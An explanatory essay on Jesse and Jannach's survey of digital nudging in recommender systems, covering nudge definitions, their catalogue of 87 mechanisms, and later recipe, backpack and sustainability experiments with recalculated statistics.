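# Mathias Jesse and Dietmar Jannach on Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems

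## What a nudge is, and what Jesse and Jannach set out to survey

*Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) examines how nudges relate to recommender systems, two subjects that researchers had mostly studied separately. A nudge is a small feature of a setting that steers people's choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items such as products, recipes or news for a particular user. Jesse and Jannach argue that a recommender system already nudges people simply by showing them some items and not others. They also collected 87 ways to nudge from the research literature and found that researchers had studied only 18 of them in recommender systems.

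Mathias Jesse was a doctoral student at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, working on a thesis about nudging in recommender systems. His supervisor there was Dietmar Jannach, a computer scientist who studies such systems. The topic came out of discussions between the two, according to *You may also be interested in this better alternative …*, the university's short profile of Jesse. Its example is a website for Christmas biscuit recipes, and the thesis was to examine what could steer visitors towards recipes with less sugar and fat.

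### What a recommender system is for

An online catalogue holds far more than a screen can show. A typical recommender system estimates how relevant each item is to a user, often from that user's past behaviour. It leaves out most of the catalogue (filtering) and puts the rest in order, usually with the most likely match at the top (ranking). Online shops use recommender systems to suggest further products, Spotify uses them to suggest tracks and artists, and social media sites use them to fill news feeds.

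Users want a recommender system to help them find something suitable without facing every option at once. The provider, the organisation that runs the system and decides what to optimise it for, wants sales or engagement. Jesse and Jannach observe that academic research mostly focuses on the user's interests and assumes that the provider will also gain in the long run, for instance because users come to trust the recommendations. In practice, a provider may also build its profit into the ranking, and its interests can then conflict with the user's.

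Recommending what users will probably like also does not by itself draw their attention to what they might do well to try. Jesse and Jannach suggest that if a recipe site has learned that someone likes unhealthy food, it could keep truthfully recommending such dishes and visibly highlight a healthier one in the list. *Integrating Digital Food Nudges and Recommender Systems Current Status and Future Directions* (2025), a review of work on food, reports that recommender systems ease choice overload but have limited direct influence on healthier choices.

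### The cafeteria

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea of the nudge in their book *Nudge* (2008). It begins with an invented character, Carolyn, who runs food services for a city's schools. She keeps the menus the same but has the cafeterias arrange the food differently. Some put desserts first and others put them last, and some put French fries at eye level while others put carrot sticks there. In the example, the rearrangement alone raises or lowers consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent, which is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one.

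Thaler and Sunstein call Carolyn a choice architect. She arranges the choice architecture, which Jesse and Jannach, following *Choice Architecture* by Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, define as the environment in which people make decisions. She cannot avoid this role, because the food has to be placed somewhere. Her friends suggest that she could arrange the food for the students' good, at random, for profit, to favor the supplier offering the largest bribe, or to try to reproduce what the children would pick on their own.

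That last suggestion is close to what a recommender system attempts when it predicts what a user will like. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that a cafeteria can do this, because children's choices depend on the order of the food, which makes it hard to say what they would pick "on their own". A system that learns from clicks has the same difficulty, because people made those clicks on lists that an earlier version of the system had already ordered.

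Thaler and Sunstein prefer the arrangement that leaves the students best off, and they call the general policy libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people can still go their own way, and paternalistic because the choice architect tries to improve their lives. The book's standard for improvement is that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". But five years earlier, in *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) wanted the benefit measured "as objectively as possible", and they declined to treat what people choose as proof of what is good for them. The difference matters on a recipe site, where nutrition data can show whether a dish is healthier but only the user can judge whether it made for a better dinner.

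### Three conditions and four cases

In the book, a nudge is any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid".

The third condition, that the person benefits, comes from libertarian paternalism and is not in the definition itself. *The DINU-Model* (Meske and Potthoff, 2017) cites an early objection to this omission, made by Hausman and Welch in 2010. Jesse and Jannach include the benefit in the term's meaning, so nudging in the strict sense is always done for the good of the person nudged. The table applies all three conditions to four cases.

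| Case | Do options stay open? | Do incentives barely change? | Does the person benefit? | Strict nudge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment in a pension plan | Yes, employees can opt out | Yes | Usually | Yes, for most employees |
| Ban on junk food in a cafeteria | No | Irrelevant once the food is gone | Perhaps | No |
| Tax on candy | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| Travel insurance preselected at booking | Yes, buyers can remove it | Yes | Often not | Not for buyers who did not want it |

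A default is the option that takes effect when someone does nothing, and in most American workplace pension plans the default was to stay out. Thaler and Sunstein's 2003 paper reports Madrian and Shea's finding that initial participation rose from 49 to 86 percent when an employer made enrolment the default. Thaler and Sunstein's evidence that employees benefit is indirect. Most employees join eventually anyway, and very few of those enrolled automatically leave. They grant that some people who are short of cash may end up worse off. The third condition therefore holds for most employees but can fail for some.

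Preselected insurance influences buyers in the same way. Weinmann, Schneider and vom Brocke (2016), in *Digital Nudging*, mention low-cost European airlines that present non-essential options in ways that nudge customers into buying them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *A person selling air travel may not include flight cancellation insurance* (2012), describes a similar case involving a booking portal, ebookers.com, rather than an airline. The portal automatically added cancellation insurance to the trip's running total, and a notice at the bottom of the page explained how to refuse it. The court held that sellers may offer such insurance only on an opt-in basis.

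The pension plan and the insurance differ only on the third condition. Weinmann and colleagues still speak of nudges in the airline case, but call them unethical. Jesse and Jannach remark that they would not be nudges on a strict reading of Thaler and Sunstein. The strict usage reserves the word for designs that benefit the person choosing. Awkwardly, this means nobody can tell from the screen alone whether a feature is a nudge, since a traveller with a sick parent, for example, may be glad of the insurance. The European rule avoids the problem by forbidding the preselection whether or not the insurance is worth having.

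The first condition is also imprecise. Putting candy in an obscure corner makes it harder to get, and Thaler and Sunstein concede in a footnote that this is a kind of cost, which they accept as long as it is low. In a list of recommendations, an item on the second page is easy to reach, while one on the fiftieth is barely available in practice. Thaler and Sunstein give no rule for where to draw the line.

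### Two definitions of digital nudging

Researchers who applied the idea to software had to decide which of these conditions to keep. Weinmann and colleagues define digital nudging as the use of interface design elements to guide people's behaviour in digital choice environments, meaning screens that call for a judgement or a decision. They say that nudges should help people choose better, but their definition does not require this or mention freedom of choice.

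This definition does not require a nudge to benefit the person nudged. The same three authors, Schneider, Weinmann and vom Brocke (2018), advise designers in *Digital Nudging* to start from the organisation's goals, which for an online shop means more sales. In one of their examples, a crowdfunding experiment with 96 participants, 69 percent chose an e-book for a $10 pledge over the e-book plus a hardcover for $20. When the researchers added a decoy that no one would sensibly want, the hardcover alone for $20, 68 percent chose the $20 bundle. The decoy counts as a digital nudge whether or not the backers were glad to get the hardcover. Schneider and colleagues do warn that steering people to their own detriment is unethical and may backfire on the organisation, but this is advice to designers, not part of the definition.

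Meske and Potthoff found the definition too narrow because the content or form of a message can nudge people, just as a button can. They also found it too loose because it omitted the subtlety of a nudge and the person's freedom to decide. They define digital nudging as a subtle use of design, information and interaction elements to guide behaviour in digital environments without restricting freedom of choice. Mirsch, Lehrer and Jung (2017) also treat nudges as subtle, describing them in *Digital Nudging* as "relatively minor changes to decision environments".

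A green label on a healthier recipe is a digital nudge under both definitions. An email reminder clearly fits Meske and Potthoff's definition, but it fits the other only if a message's wording counts as interface design. Preselected insurance fits both because neither requires a nudge to be beneficial, although Meske and Potthoff say elsewhere in their paper that concern for people's welfare should guide digital nudging too.

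Recommender systems are harder to classify. The wider definition suits them better, because choosing which items to show is more about information than about buttons and colours. But that definition also requires freedom of choice, and Jesse and Jannach point out that a system which filters some options out entirely would violate this requirement. Whether it does depends largely on whether users can still find the missing items another way, such as through a search box. Jesse and Jannach deliberately avoid committing to either definition and include techniques that other researchers would call persuasion, which makes their catalogue fuller but leaves its limits less certain.

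### How they searched, and what was missing

Jesse and Jannach searched electronic libraries, including Web of Science, SpringerLink, IEEE Xplore and PubMed, for "nudge", "nudging", "digital nudge" or "digital nudging" together with "recommender" or "recommender systems". They read the titles and abstracts and kept papers that appeared after 2008, the year the book made the term popular, and that described a nudge and linked it in some way to recommendations.

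Jesse and Jannach then used snowballing, following citations from the papers they had already found to similar ones. This step added work on digital nudging that did not necessarily deal with recommender systems, which the catalogue needed because it was meant to include mechanisms that no one had yet tried in those systems. The whole procedure produced 111 papers, and 63 remained after they removed duplicates and checked relevance. For comparison, Bergram, Djokovic and colleagues (2022), in *The Digital Landscape of Nudging*, later gathered 73 papers that had empirically tested digital nudges of any kind.

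The search relied on the word "nudge", so it could miss work by psychologists and computer scientists who had been testing the same effects under other names. Jesse and Jannach acknowledge that they may have missed such studies, and one they did find, on decoys in financial services, never used the term. Their list of libraries also omits that of the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the proceedings of a leading conference on recommender systems, although some of its papers reached the survey anyway. The mechanisms they say researchers "have not explored" are therefore those for which this search found no studies.

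In *23 Ways to Nudge*, Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 papers from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and sorted the nudges in them into 23 mechanisms. The review did not consider recommender systems as a means of nudging, and Jesse and Jannach wanted to fill that gap. They found the omission somewhat surprising, since helping people choose better is a typical reason for building a recommender system. The review's selection rules may partly explain it. Caraban and colleagues accepted only new prototypes and excluded articles about techniques in commercial systems, and most people encounter recommendations on commercial sites.

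The omission was not complete, however. Caraban and colleagues discuss four studies that Jesse and Jannach later count as research on recommender systems:

- a list of wireless networks with the most secure at the top
- search results laid out in a grid instead of a list
- an online supermarket that offered lower-calorie swaps
- a snack-ordering site that kept unhealthy snacks for the last pages

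The 2019 review lists these under headings such as "positioning" and "hiding" and does not group them as one kind of software. Karlsen and Andersen, whom Jesse and Jannach cite, had already treated recommendations as nudges in 2019. The field still lacked a full list of nudging mechanisms with a record of which ones anyone had tried in a recommender system.

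## The catalogue of 87 mechanisms, and why a recommendation is already a nudge

Jesse and Jannach had to choose their terms before they could list ways to nudge. Other researchers had called them choice architecture tools, intervention techniques, nudge principles or simply nudges, and some had mixed ways of nudging with the psychology behind them. Jesse and Jannach use "nudging mechanism" for a practical way to nudge, such as preselecting an option. They use "psychological phenomenon" for the tendency in human judgement meant to make the mechanism work, such as a preference for leaving things as they are.

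### Four categories

The catalogue groups mechanisms by what the designer changes. The examples in the table apply some of them to a recipe site.

| Category | What the designer changes | Examples | Number given in the text | Number in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision information | What people learn about the options, and how | Simplifying a nutrition table; warning about salt; printing the calories in bold | "About half" | 42 |
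| Decision structure | How the options are arranged and how much effort each takes | Preselecting a side salad; putting soups first | 23 | 22 |
| Decision assistance | The help people get in carrying out their plans | Reminding users of a goal to eat less fat; letting them commit to a week's menu in advance | 8 | 12 |
| Social decision appeal | The social and emotional meaning of a choice | Showing what most people cooked; quoting a respected chef | 11 | 11 |

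The appendix names and describes every mechanism, and its entries add up to 87. The text's figures for two categories are wrong, but the errors do not affect the total. The figure of eight for decision assistance covers only one of that category's two groups, the one about commitment, and leaves out four kinds of reminder and guidance.

The first three categories come from *A review and taxonomy of choice architecture techniques* by Münscher, Vetter and Scheuerle (2016). According to the manuscript of that paper reprinted in Max Vetter's doctoral thesis, *Possibilities, boundaries, and consequences of choice architecture* (2016), the three collected 127 previously tested interventions and sorted them until no new type turned up, which left nine techniques. Four other people then independently sorted 55 of the interventions. All four agreed on 47 percent, and at least three agreed on 73 percent.

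Jesse and Jannach kept the nine techniques as subcategories and added four of their own: making information more salient, improving the messenger's reputation, stirring empathy, and using a single known psychological phenomenon. They also created the fourth category because they had found social and emotional mechanisms, such as appeals to a sense of responsibility, hard to place in existing schemes. Münscher and colleagues had treated the behaviour of other people as one more kind of information.

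Either choice is defensible, since "most people cooked this" is both a fact and a form of social pressure. But Jesse and Jannach report no test of whether other people would sort the mechanisms as they did. Their standard for inclusion was also lower, since a mechanism could be included because an earlier author had named it, even if nobody had tried it.

### Why a default works

Suppose a site's weekly menu planner has vegetable soup preselected for Monday, and most users keep it. Jesse and Jannach found three phenomena in the literature that might explain this:

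- Status quo bias: people tend to prefer the current state of affairs, and the soup is already on the menu.
- Loss aversion: losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, so giving up the soup may feel worse than getting a burger feels good.
- Decision inertia: people often stay with what they have because they never get round to making a new choice.

Münscher and colleagues mention another possibility, implied endorsement, in which users take the preselection as advice from the site.

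These explanations lead to different predictions. If users keep the default out of inertia, a one-click button for swapping dishes should weaken its effect. If they keep it because they take it as advice, the button should matter less than whether they trust the site. The usage data can't distinguish between the explanations because they show only that people kept the soup.

Caraban and colleagues describe an experiment with office printers that has the same ambiguity. Making double-sided printing the default cut paper use by 15 percent. The effect was still there after six months but soon disappeared when new printers arrived with single-sided printing as the default. The result shows that people followed the setting, but any of the phenomena above could be the reason.

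One phenomenon can also explain several mechanisms. Loss aversion might explain the effects of both a default and paying teachers a bonus in advance, then asking for it back if they perform poorly. Münscher and colleagues therefore sorted interventions by what the designer does rather than by the mental process involved.

Vetter and Florian Kutzner tested whether strong attitudes weaken the effect of defaults in two experiments, with 560 and 535 participants, on hypothetical choices between electricity providers. A green default more than quadrupled the odds of choosing green electricity, and strong environmental attitudes did not reduce its effect. Many researchers had expected defaults to work mainly on people without strong views.

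### How much psychology the literature supplied

Across the papers they reviewed, Jesse and Jannach counted 58 psychological phenomena, from anchoring (the pull of a value seen earlier on a later judgement) to the sunk-cost fallacy. But they found an explicit link to one of these phenomena for only 22 of the 87 mechanisms, about a quarter. Their table of these links has 23 rows, and a draft of the survey dated November 2020 also gives the number as 23.

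In at least nine of the rows, the mechanism and the phenomenon have practically the same name. Framing is attributed to framing, for example, and availability to the availability heuristic. These pairings don't explain why the mechanisms work, which leaves at most 14 mechanisms with a separate phenomenon behind them. The list of 58 has a similar problem, because it includes the "default effect", which is just a name for the fact that defaults work, and regression to the mean, which is a statistical pattern.

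Jesse and Jannach conclude that many mechanisms may rest on researchers' experience rather than on theory. They argue that the cause of an effect is even harder to identify because designers can build the same mechanism in many ways and each mechanism can draw on several phenomena at once. A "healthy" label might work because it is green, because it is informative or because it sounds like advice. They therefore recommend designing and evaluating the system as a whole.

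This also makes it risky to apply a result from one site to another. Caraban and colleagues saw no clear relation between the mechanism a designer used and whether it worked, because success depended on how the designer had built it and in what context. *Explorations in Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices* (2021) later examined how much a nudge's success with food choices depends on which nudge is chosen and how much on its implementation.

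### Biases listed as mechanisms

If a mechanism is a way to nudge, a designer should be able to carry it out, as with "setting defaults". A designer can't carry out "optimism and overconfidence", because Jesse and Jannach describe it as users' tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate rewards.

Jesse and Jannach list the spotlight effect as a mechanism in their catalogue. In the review they cite, by Caraban and colleagues, this effect is people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice what they do. The mechanism that exploits the tendency is "raising the visibility of users' actions". For example, a toothbrush device has a light that lets a parent see whether a child has brushed properly. Jesse and Jannach's entry names the tendency but leaves out the mechanism, which is the part a designer could copy.

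The appendix lists 19 mechanisms under "phrasing of information" and describes at least ten of them only as human tendencies, including loss aversion, the endowment effect and mental accounting. Other entries overlap heavily. "Following the herd" means doing what the majority does, while "argumentum ad populum" means accepting a claim because the majority accepts it, and a site would probably use the same sentence for both.

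Jesse and Jannach warn that the literature causes confusion by using the names of effects and mechanisms interchangeably, but they kept the affected entries. The catalogue is a good record of what researchers have called nudging, but it describes well under 87 different things a designer can do.

### One recipe page

The survey's central argument is that a typical recommender system, such as Amazon's or Netflix's, already nudges its users. Jesse and Jannach find 14 of their mechanisms in such a system. These nudges are inherent, because nobody has to add them.

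A hypothetical recipe site has 5,000 recipes and recommends ten of them to a user who has mostly saved lasagne, carbonara and fried chicken.

The page leaves out the other 4,990 dishes, including nearly all the low-fat ones. The user can still search for them, but they are harder to reach. Researchers call this hiding. Because ten dishes are easier to deal with than 5,000, the same filtering also reduces physical effort, makes choosing more convenient, simplifies the task and structures a complex choice. Jesse and Jannach count each of these as a separate mechanism.

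Macaroni cheese comes first because the system predicts this user will like it most, and a tomato and lentil pasta comes seventh. People tend to treat what they see first as more important, so the order favours the macaroni (order effects). The page also splits the dishes into "Because you saved lasagne" and "Quick dinners" (partition of options). The selection is tailored to the user (customized information) and includes dishes the user might not have thought of (suggesting alternatives).

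Every dish is also labelled with a title, a photo and a cooking time (informing). The cooking time is in bold (salience of attributes), and a banner on the macaroni advertises a discount on the ingredients (salience of incentives). Under it is a note that 2,300 people have saved the recipe, an example of the last two mechanisms, following the herd and social influence.

The page promotes fatty food because it repeats and reinforces what the user did before, even though nobody at the site intended it to. As in Carolyn's cafeteria, a different order would not be neutral either.

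The argument is strongest for hiding and order, because any system that filters and ranks must use both. Some of the other mechanisms depend on the page's design. If the site removed the bold type, the discount banner and the popularity count, four of the 14 would disappear, but the system would still filter and rank.

In the strict sense, a nudge must also benefit the person it steers. The macaroni may suit someone who wants a comforting dinner but not someone trying to lower their cholesterol. So a recommendation is always a nudge in the loose sense that it predictably steers choices, but only sometimes in the strict sense.

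### Adding an explicit nudge

Now suppose the site leaves the tomato and lentil pasta in seventh place but gives it a green border and the label "lighter choice". This is an explicit nudge, one that a designer deliberately adds to a list of recommendations.

In most of their examples, Jesse and Jannach assume that the original order stays the same. This helps researchers because if the site also moved the pasta to the top, they couldn't easily tell whether a rise in its popularity came from the border or the position.

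The inherent nudges still operate alongside the explicit one. The macaroni still benefits from its top position and popularity count, so the border has to counteract both. The explicit nudge also depends on the filter. If all ten dishes had been rich in fat, the site could only have highlighted the least fatty of them.

Online shops were already using such labels. Amazon marks some products as discounted or as "Amazon's Choice", and Jesse and Jannach note that it is not always clear whether the highlighted product is the best one for the customer. They add that the academic literature contains little about how well these labels work. *These Deals Won't Last!* (2022), a study of product badges on shopping sites, places the badges under the survey's heading "attracting attention" and notes that the survey mentions them only in a footnote.

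### Eighteen studied, 69 not

Jesse and Jannach found 16 papers that had implemented and analysed nudges in recommender systems, and three more that only proposed to. The 16 papers covered 18 of the 87 mechanisms. Defaults and visual highlighting had received the most attention, with four papers each.

Researchers had tried only 16 of the 18 mechanisms on users. The only source for public commitment is a 2019 paper by Chris Brown, one of the three proposals that Jesse and Jannach say they excluded. The source for priming is a paper that offered a concept but no user study.

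The count of 69 unexplored mechanisms is even less reliable. Some of the 69 are biases, such as overconfidence, that nobody could build into a recommender system, so part of the gap comes from the catalogue itself. The 69 also include eight of the 14 inherent mechanisms, one of which is hiding. Every recommender system hides things, so "not explored" can only mean that no paper in the survey had singled out hiding as a nudge.

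Even that is doubtful, because Caraban and colleagues had used the snack-ordering site as their example of hiding. Jesse and Jannach include the same study in their table, but they list it under decoys, defaults and informing. The broad finding still holds after these corrections, since a large majority of the usable mechanisms had no study behind them, but the exact figure of 69 is not very reliable.

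### What they proposed to try next

Jesse and Jannach then picked out mechanisms that would fit easily into a recommender system. They introduce these as examples from the 69, but their own table lists three of them, visuals, defaults and warnings, as already studied. The proposals make more sense as new applications of these mechanisms. For example, a recipe site could give the healthier dish a better photograph, preselect it, or warn users who pick something unhealthy.

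The other proposals do come from the unexplored part of the catalogue. A micro-incentive is a reward too small to matter to someone weighing costs and benefits, such as a free shopping bag that normally costs three cents. Jesse and Jannach suggest reducing delivery costs for certain products, provided the incentive does not change how people rationally see the product. This condition is hard to meet, because a larger reduction, such as four euros off the delivery of a ten-euro meal kit, would be an ordinary price cut.

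They also propose sending suggestions at the right moment, for example as phone notifications. A recipe that may be useful at five in the afternoon is a nuisance at midnight, so they call for more research on timing. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes one such recommender system, which has been sending personalised health nudges since July 2022 and reaches more than 1.1 million active users of Healthy 365, a health app in Singapore.

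Two proposals concern who delivers the message. An animated adviser might make the whole system more persuasive, whatever it recommends. Experts or celebrities could endorse particular items, and the likely benefit Jesse and Jannach give is higher sales. Higher sales benefit the provider, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement that a nudge serve the person nudged. Limited-time offers and announcements of scarce stock raise the same problem. Jesse and Jannach acknowledge that marketers use these widely, and suggest exploring them "in a positive way" without saying what that would look like.

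*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites the survey for the point that recommender research has covered only a few mechanisms. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write the short texts that tell users why they are seeing an item, and has it word them to favour greener options. "Providing an explanation" was one of the 69 mechanisms for which the survey found no recommender research.

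## Whether nudges in recommender systems change what people choose

Jesse and Jannach found only 11 studies that had measured whether a nudge in a recommender system changed people's behaviour. By their count, eight found an effect. They call this encouraging, but they counted a study as a success if at least one of its nudges worked, and several of the eight also included nudges that failed.

### Eight out of eleven

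One of the successes was an app by Turland and colleagues for choosing a wireless network on an Android phone. People chose the more secure networks more often when colour made them stand out. Moving those networks up the list had no significant effect on its own, although colour and order together worked best. In another success, Elsweiler, Trattner and Harvey used machine learning to predict which food photos attract people, then picked photos that favoured the recipes with less fat. People chose the healthier recipe in 62.2 percent of decisions.

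Forwood and colleagues offered shoppers lower-calorie swaps in an online supermarket, but the food people bought had about the same number of calories per gram overall as it did without the offers. Bothos and colleagues sent travellers messages in favour of greener routes and could not detect any change in the travellers' behaviour.

Nudges look less effective when counted individually rather than by study. In the survey's summaries, about ten nudges or combinations of nudges worked and eight did not. Gena and colleagues ran by far the largest study, with 20,933 users of a news site. It counts as a success because negative framing got people to read the promoted articles, even though appeals to majority opinion did not.

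Most of the studies were much smaller. One had eight participants, and the median was 100 after Jesse and Jannach excluded two outliers. Suppose a study splits 100 people into two equal groups, and 20 percent of the group without a nudge choose a certain dish. The study will usually detect an effect if the nudge raises this share to about 46 percent, but it will usually miss a rise to 30 percent. A null result from such a study is therefore only weak evidence against a modest effect.

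Only two papers examined longer-term effects, both by Bothos and colleagues and about greener routes. Travellers often accepted the suggestions in the 2015 paper, but the 2016 paper found no change. No study with a documented length ran for more than two months.

The tally also seems to contain a mistake. Jesse and Jannach list the snack-ordering study by Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2011) under "no effects" because its decoys did not significantly change what people ordered. But the study also tested a default, which Jesse and Jannach later called "very effective" in *Explorations in Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices*. Under the survey's rule, the study should count as a success, which makes the total nine out of 11.

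They also suggest that this default may have done so well partly because of the extra effort needed to choose anything else, and not only because it was preselected. People had to press buttons to see all the snacks.

### A recommendation that nobody follows

A recommendation can change what people choose even if they don't choose the recommended item. In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) asked 164 people to choose from 18 backpacks and 239 people to choose from 24 hotels in fictitious online shops. Half of each group saw one item marked as a recommendation. The researchers had selected this item at random so that its quality could not explain the results.

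The recommended backpack was chosen by 6.7 percent of people and the recommended hotel by 3.8 percent. People choosing at random would have picked them 5.6 percent of the time (one in 18) and 4.2 percent of the time (one in 24). Only about 80 people saw a recommended backpack, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for it, but not a large one.

The recommendation still affected which of the other backpacks people chose. The chosen backpacks weighed an average of 2.26 kilograms when the recommended one was light (1.7 to 2.8 kilograms) and 2.60 kilograms when it was heavy (2.9 to 4.0 kilograms). That is an increase of 0.34 kilograms, or 15 percent. The paper reports 13 percent, which comes from dividing the difference by 2.60 instead of 2.26.

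This is an example of anchoring. In the paper's regression, when the recommended backpack was one kilogram heavier, the chosen one was about 260 grams heavier on average. About 18 percent of any difference in the recommended backpack's price carried over to the price of the chosen one, compared with about 20 percent for hotels. Hotel choices also moved towards the recommended hotel's guest rating and its distance from the city centre, but not towards its number of stars. Köcher and colleagues suggest that people may already have had a star category in mind.

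The researchers found no evidence that people who knew a lot about backpacks or hotels were less susceptible. The reason for the effect is less clear. People may adjust from the first number that catches their attention, or they may trust the shop and feel safer choosing something close to its suggestion. If trust is the reason, the effect should weaken when people learn that the recommendation is random, but the experiment did not test this. Most participants were students, the average age was about 22, and nobody bought anything.

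The same four researchers published a longer study in the *Journal of Retailing* in 2019. As Jesse and Jannach summarise it, recommending a particularly large backpack led people to choose larger backpacks on average, but not to choose the recommended one more often. Jesse and Jannach therefore advise researchers to measure more than whether people pick the nudged item. A shop could raise average spending by recommending an expensive model that hardly anyone buys, and a researcher who counted only sales of that model would conclude that the nudge had failed.

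### Six recipes, one of them nudged

In 2021 Jesse, Jannach and a colleague ran two experiments on recipe choice. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants picked three of five food categories and then chose one of six popular recipes in each. In the first experiment, 79 people saw nudges and 78 did not.

Each category had its own nudge, which always applied to the second recipe in the list. The vegetarian dish had a coloured background, the pasta dish was preselected, and the fish dish had the line "90% of other people liked this" above it. The sandwich had a hybrid nudge, which combined preselection with that line. The table shows how often people chose the second recipe with and without the nudge. The last column is recalculated from these counts.

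| Nudge | Category | Chosen with the nudge | Chosen without it | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Vegetarian | 14 of 52 (26.9%) | 8 of 44 (18.2%) | 1.0 |
| Default | Pasta | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 14 of 51 (27.5%) | 1.7 |
| Social text | Fish | 10 of 43 (23.3%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 1.6 |
| Hybrid | Sandwiches | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 11 of 50 (22.0%) | 14.8 |

Chi-squared measures how far the two groups differ compared with what chance would usually produce. In a comparison like this one, a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only the hybrid nudge has a value that high.

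The published value for the hybrid nudge is much lower, at 5.25. The usual test compares how many people chose the nudged sandwich with how many chose another one. The published value seems to come from comparing the 34 people who chose it with everyone who made a choice, which counts those 34 twice. That calculation gives exactly the published 5.2503 when it uses a standard correction for small samples and 59 decisions instead of the table's 58. The mistake made the evidence for the hybrid nudge look weaker than it is, but correcting it does not change which nudges were significant.

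The other three nudges may still have had some effect. Across all three, people chose the nudged recipe in 42 of 140 decisions (30 percent), compared with 27 of 135 (20 percent) without a nudge. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

In the second experiment, 49 new participants saw the hybrid nudge in these four categories. They chose the nudged recipe in 73 of 121 decisions (60.3 percent), compared with 38 of 185 (20.5 percent) in the group without nudges. The usual chi-squared test gives a value above 10 in every category.

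The second experiment also shows that the hybrid nudge did better than either of its parts. With the default alone, 40 percent of participants had chosen the pasta dish, compared with 72 percent with the hybrid. The share choosing the fish dish rose from 23 percent with the social text alone to 51 percent with the hybrid. Perhaps the line about other people gave participants a reason to accept the dish the site had preselected.

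These comparisons are less reliable than those in the first experiment because the researchers reused that experiment's group without nudges, so participants were not randomly assigned to see the hybrid nudge or none. The new group was 76 percent male, compared with 57 percent in the first experiment, though its members gave similar answers about cooking and healthy eating. Such differences between the groups could not easily explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

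Desserts instead had a warning about alcohol or high calories, which appeared when someone picked a dessert with either. In the first experiment, 17 of 39 people then changed their choice, and about three quarters of those who switched chose a dish with no alcohol or fewer calories. In the second, about 37 percent changed their choice. The researchers had no comparison group for the warning, so some people might have reconsidered after any interruption.

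Nudges also made people choose faster. In the first experiment, people took about 60 seconds per choice with nudges and about 76 seconds without them, excluding desserts. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their choices. In the second experiment, participants chose the nudged dish 73 out of 147 times, but mentioned a recommendation in only 15 of their explanations.

These participants may have cared more about speed than someone planning dinner would. They earned one dollar for a task that took about 21 minutes on average, and accepting a preselected recipe saves time. More than a third of the recruits failed an attention check, according to the early report of the experiments. The researchers excluded them, but those who passed may also have been in a hurry.

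The experiments show that a site can steer people towards a dish, but not that nudges make people eat better. Apart from the warning, the nudges promoted whichever recipe was second in the list, whether or not it was the healthiest. The same design would work just as well for the lasagne with the most fat. Participants also didn't have to cook or eat what they chose.

### When the recommendations already fit

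Everyone in the recipe experiments saw the same six dishes in a category. A real recommender system is designed to show options that already suit the user, so a nudge may be less likely to change the choice. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, which Jannach co-wrote in July 2026, tests nudges with recommendations tailored to the user.

The 529 participants first said what they wanted from an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. The system then recommended four options that matched their most important wishes equally well. Two of the four had a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. A large language model wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option, and the researchers varied what it wrote about that feature.

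| Explanation of the sustainable options | Example of the idea | Share choosing a sustainable option |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | This coffee suits your taste | 51% |
| Plain disclosure | It also has recycled packaging | 54% |
| Framing | Its packaging helps reduce landfill waste | 69% |
| Social norm | Similar customers have chosen it for its packaging | 67% |

Stating the feature plainly made no significant difference, even though a badge marked the sustainable options. Presenting it as a benefit, or saying that other customers had chosen the product because of it, clearly raised the share of sustainable choices. The results were similar for coffee and hotels, which suggests that the effect is not limited to cheap, routine purchases.

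Participants rated the plain explanations about half a point more useful, on a seven-point scale, than explanations that left sustainability out, but they didn't act on the plain ones. A company that tested its explanations only with a questionnaire would have concluded that plain disclosure worked.

The set-up probably favoured the nudges. The researchers hid brand names, prices and customer ratings and made sure that all four options fitted equally well, so people had few other reasons to prefer one. A sentence about landfill could then decide the choice. It might matter much less if another coffee were two euros cheaper. The choices were also hypothetical, and each person made only one.

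Another problem is that the popularity claims in the social-norm explanations were made up, like the 90 percent figure in the recipe experiments. The model had received no data on what other customers did. The researchers checked the explanations against the product data and found support for 99 percent of the sustainability claims, but they did not check the statements about other customers. The result shows that people respond to such statements, but a site's true figures might be less impressive.

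Satisfaction with the choice stayed the same in this experiment, as it had with the recipes. However, citing earlier work, the researchers note that cues placed beside a recommendation can lower people's opinion of the system and their intention to keep using it. The survey suggests highlighting music that might broaden a listener's taste, but this won't work if the highlighting makes listeners think less of the service and stop using it.

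### What the reviews add

Two recent reviews cover far more studies, though mainly about food and exercise. El Majjodi, Starke and Trattner, in *Integrating Digital Food Nudges and Recommender Systems* (2025), conclude that various nudges could support healthier choices in food recommender systems. They consider user studies the best way to evaluate such systems.

*Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention* (Forberger, Reisch and colleagues, 2026) found 94 evaluations with users in 68 articles. Of these evaluations, 68 (72 percent) reported only positive results, almost the same share as the survey's eight out of 11. The other 26 reported mixed, negative or null results.

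The figure is hard to interpret because a "positive" result could mean that people ate better or only that they liked the app. Only seven of the evaluations were randomised controlled trials, and Forberger and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. Most of the articles were about recommender systems without added nudges. Eleven dealt with nudges alone, and these produced eight of the results that were not purely positive. Only two combined a nudge with a recommender system, and one of those had mixed results. The search ended in October 2023.

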